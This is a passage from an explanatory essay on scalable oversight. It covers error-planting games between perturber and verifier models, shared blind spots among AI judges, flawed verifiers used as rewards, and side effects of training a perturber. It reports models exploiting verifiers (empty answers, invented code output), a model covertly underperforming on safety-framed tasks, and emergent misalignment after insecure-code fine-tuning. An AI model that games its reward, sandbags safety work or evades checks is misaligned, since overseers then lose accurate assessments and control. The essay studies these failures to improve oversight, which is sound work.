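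Suppose a batch of work contains 80 errors of a kind reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 of a kind they catch 10% of the time, so they catch 74 of the 100. Training then cuts the first kind to 8 and leaves the second at 20. Reviewers now catch about 9 of the 28, or 33%. If the developer still assumes a catch rate of 74%, they will estimate from those 9 catches that about 3 errors remain, when there are about 19.

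In this example, training reduced the number of undetected errors from 26 to 19, but the harm came from the developer's false confidence. Training can also increase the number if some hidden errors make the work more likely to be approved, for instance because a flawed experiment gives a cleaner result than a sound one.

A planting game applies similar pressure on purpose, but the designer has labels for the errors and can train the verifier on them. This is the strongest reason to expect retraining to keep up. Training on these errors helps only if the perturber and the model under review make similar ones. However, the perturber tries to be wrong without being caught, whereas a research agent tries to produce results that reviewers will like.

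Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to differ from human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Errors planted by people, as in CriticGPT's training, would probably not include mistakes like this. A model could plant this one, but only if it recognised the file name as a mistake.

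In most sciences, later work would expose such an error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before discovering that its safety assessment was wrong.

### When both players have the same blind spots

Many of the planting games build the perturber and the verifier from one model, which limits the errors that can appear in them. Suppose the model wrongly treats as true the claim that every continuous curve has a smooth point somewhere. It won't insert this claim when prompted to plant a mistake in a proof. If the claim turns up in a proof that the designer has labelled correct, the verifier earns reward for accepting it, so it could win every round and still treat the false claim as true.

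Self-play is better suited to errors the model would recognise if it looked carefully, such as a dropped minus sign. Rising self-play scores are therefore better evidence of careful checking than of new understanding.

Labels from outside the model reduce the problem. Kirchner and colleagues' game, for example, labels solutions using a known final answer, so a solution based on a shared misconception is marked incorrect if the misconception changes the answer. This method doesn't work for tasks without known answers.

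Using a different model as the perturber should also help, though perhaps less than hoped. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If each judge missed 10% of errors, nine independent judges would all miss the same error about once in a billion cases, while two would do so once in a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this kind of correlation to shared weights, training processes and data. Even models from different companies can learn from much of the same text.

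The correlation also affects how people should combine evidence. Ten AI-written studies that each find a system safe may provide little more evidence than one if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the combined assessment can then be badly overconfident even if every study correctly reports its own uncertainty.

### When the verifier becomes a reward

A developer may want to use a trained verifier to reward another model, as OpenAI does with reward models based on human preferences. The verifier's mistakes then affect what the other model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with chains of decimal sums, whose true answers they could calculate. They added known flaws to a perfect checker and used it to train two small models.

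Flipping the checker's verdicts at random mostly slowed learning. Making it reject correct answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. The lasting damage came from flaws that made the checker accept wrong answers in a predictable way. In one version, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and still worked through the sums, but accuracy stopped rising too soon. When it was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

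The difference depended on what else the model did when it used the trigger word. A flaw did more damage when the model already used the word fairly often and when using it gave the model a large reward advantage. The checker's overall error rate did not predict this damage well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only caused a plateau.

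For random errors, there is a simple rule. The learning signal shrinks in proportion to

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

In its final PRM800K test, Self-Play Critic missed 23.1% of wrong steps and raised false alarms on 25.2% of correct ones, so J is about 0.52. If those errors were random, a model rewarded by this verifier would learn roughly half as fast as one rewarded by a perfect verifier. Some models can tolerate far more noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on competition mathematics after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the noise. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

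A trained verifier probably misses particular kinds of mistake rather than erring at random, and a model rewarded by it can learn to make those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model judged mathematics answers during training, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another study, a fine-tuned judge was more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward, because the model learned to exploit it. A verifier's high score on a fixed set of planted errors could be misleading for the same reason.

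False alarms can be the main problem for a person reading a verifier's reports, especially when errors are rare. When the verifier is used to train a model, a false alarm usually wastes time, but the model can learn to repeat a kind of error that the verifier reliably misses. A developer might therefore want a stricter verifier for training than for helping human reviewers.

The reward can't reveal that this is happening. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then

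share of answers that are correct = p(1 − q)

Suppose the verifier accepts 60 of 100 answers at first, and 10 of the 60 are wrong. Later it accepts 85, and 40 of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.85, while the number of correct answers has fallen from 50 to 45.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from one in which all the accepted answers are correct. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the record would be the same whichever accepted answers were correct. More data from the same verifier therefore doesn't help, but audits do, because they check accepted answers by some independent means. In experiments that included a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

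Planted errors also provide independent labels, but only for the perturber's texts, not for the answers that the verifier approves from the model in training. To make the perturber's texts more like those answers, a developer could start the perturber from the latest version of the model in training, have it search for the verifier's weaknesses, and retrain the verifier on what it finds. Kirchner and colleagues' training rounds work much like this. However, the model in training can exploit any weakness that the perturber hasn't found yet, so the developer would still need audits to know whether the perturber was finding weaknesses first.

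### Whether the perturber is trying

Retraining also depends on the perturber making its errors as hard to find as it can. If it holds back, the verifier looks stronger than it is. In the second round of Self-Play Critic, the perturber's valid errors fooled the updated verifier 13.2% of the time. A perturber capable of fooling the verifier a third of the time would get about the same score if it planted obvious errors in 60% of the games. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the score alone can't rule it out.

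A model may hold back without planning to weaken its overseer. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model mostly did not refuse openly. A request to write errors that fool a safety reviewer could trigger similar reluctance.

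Rewarding the perturber for successful errors works against this, but a perturber that never attempts a certain kind of error is never rewarded for it, so training doesn't encourage that kind. If the perturber is a fixed model working from instructions, like GPT-4.1 in George's experiment, rewards can't change which errors it attempts.

A designer could test for reluctance by describing the same task to the perturber in two ways, once as setting an exam for students and once as testing a safety monitor, and comparing how many of its errors go undetected. A gap would show that the model underperformed under one description. Equal results would be less conclusive, because the model might be reluctant in both cases. Trying perturbers from several model families would also help, because they may not all be reluctant about the same things.

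### Side effects of training a perturber

Training a perturber to write convincing errors might change how it behaves outside the game. The best-known warning is Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment, they fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on ordinary prompts unrelated to code. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most strongly.

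Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had openly requested for educational purposes, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The code was just as insecure, so the difference seems to lie in what the answer implied about the model. Supplying insecure code on request for a lesson doesn't betray the user the way slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's program does.

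Planting games look more like the educational version of Betley and colleagues' experiment, because the perturber's instructions ask for an error. Kirchner and colleagues also told their sneaky prover that the flawed solution was for a study aid. This similarity is reassuring but not conclusive, because the training differs. Betley and colleagues trained their models, including the educational control, to imitate fixed examples, with no reward for avoiding detection. Most perturbers learn by reinforcement and get more reward when another model fails to notice the error.

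Later work turned the control into a training method. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training with prompts that openly request the unwanted behaviour, then leaving out that request when the model is in use. If the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it by default. A second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting* found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented broad misalignment from training on insecure code, while ones that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well. The tendency remained, though, and even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring it out again.

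The evidence from reinforcement learning is more relevant to perturbers but less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study in which inoculation prompts only partly protected against reward hacking.

The simplest precaution is to keep the two players' weights separate and never deploy the perturber. Any damage then stays in a model that exists only to plant errors. Games such as the Hide and Seek Game and Self-Play SWE-RL use one set of weights for both roles, so training the perturber also changes the model the developer wants to keep. A developer who shares weights could test for side effects by giving the model ordinary requests, without telling it to plant errors, and checking whether it makes more hidden errors or otherwise behaves worse than before the game.

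### Irving and Yudkowsky on the size of the problem

Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's transcript (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

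Irving and Yudkowsky disagree, but both doubt that present methods are good enough. Yudkowsky also claims that institutions could fail to use a sound method carefully even if researchers found one, and better results from a planting game would do little to address that concern.

In an interview with Reed, Irving describes the strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as character training, some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. If character training fails, the other two parts depend on checkers that can catch a stronger model's mistakes. Irving next wants to see debate experiments with more human participants and datasets built to include obfuscated arguments.
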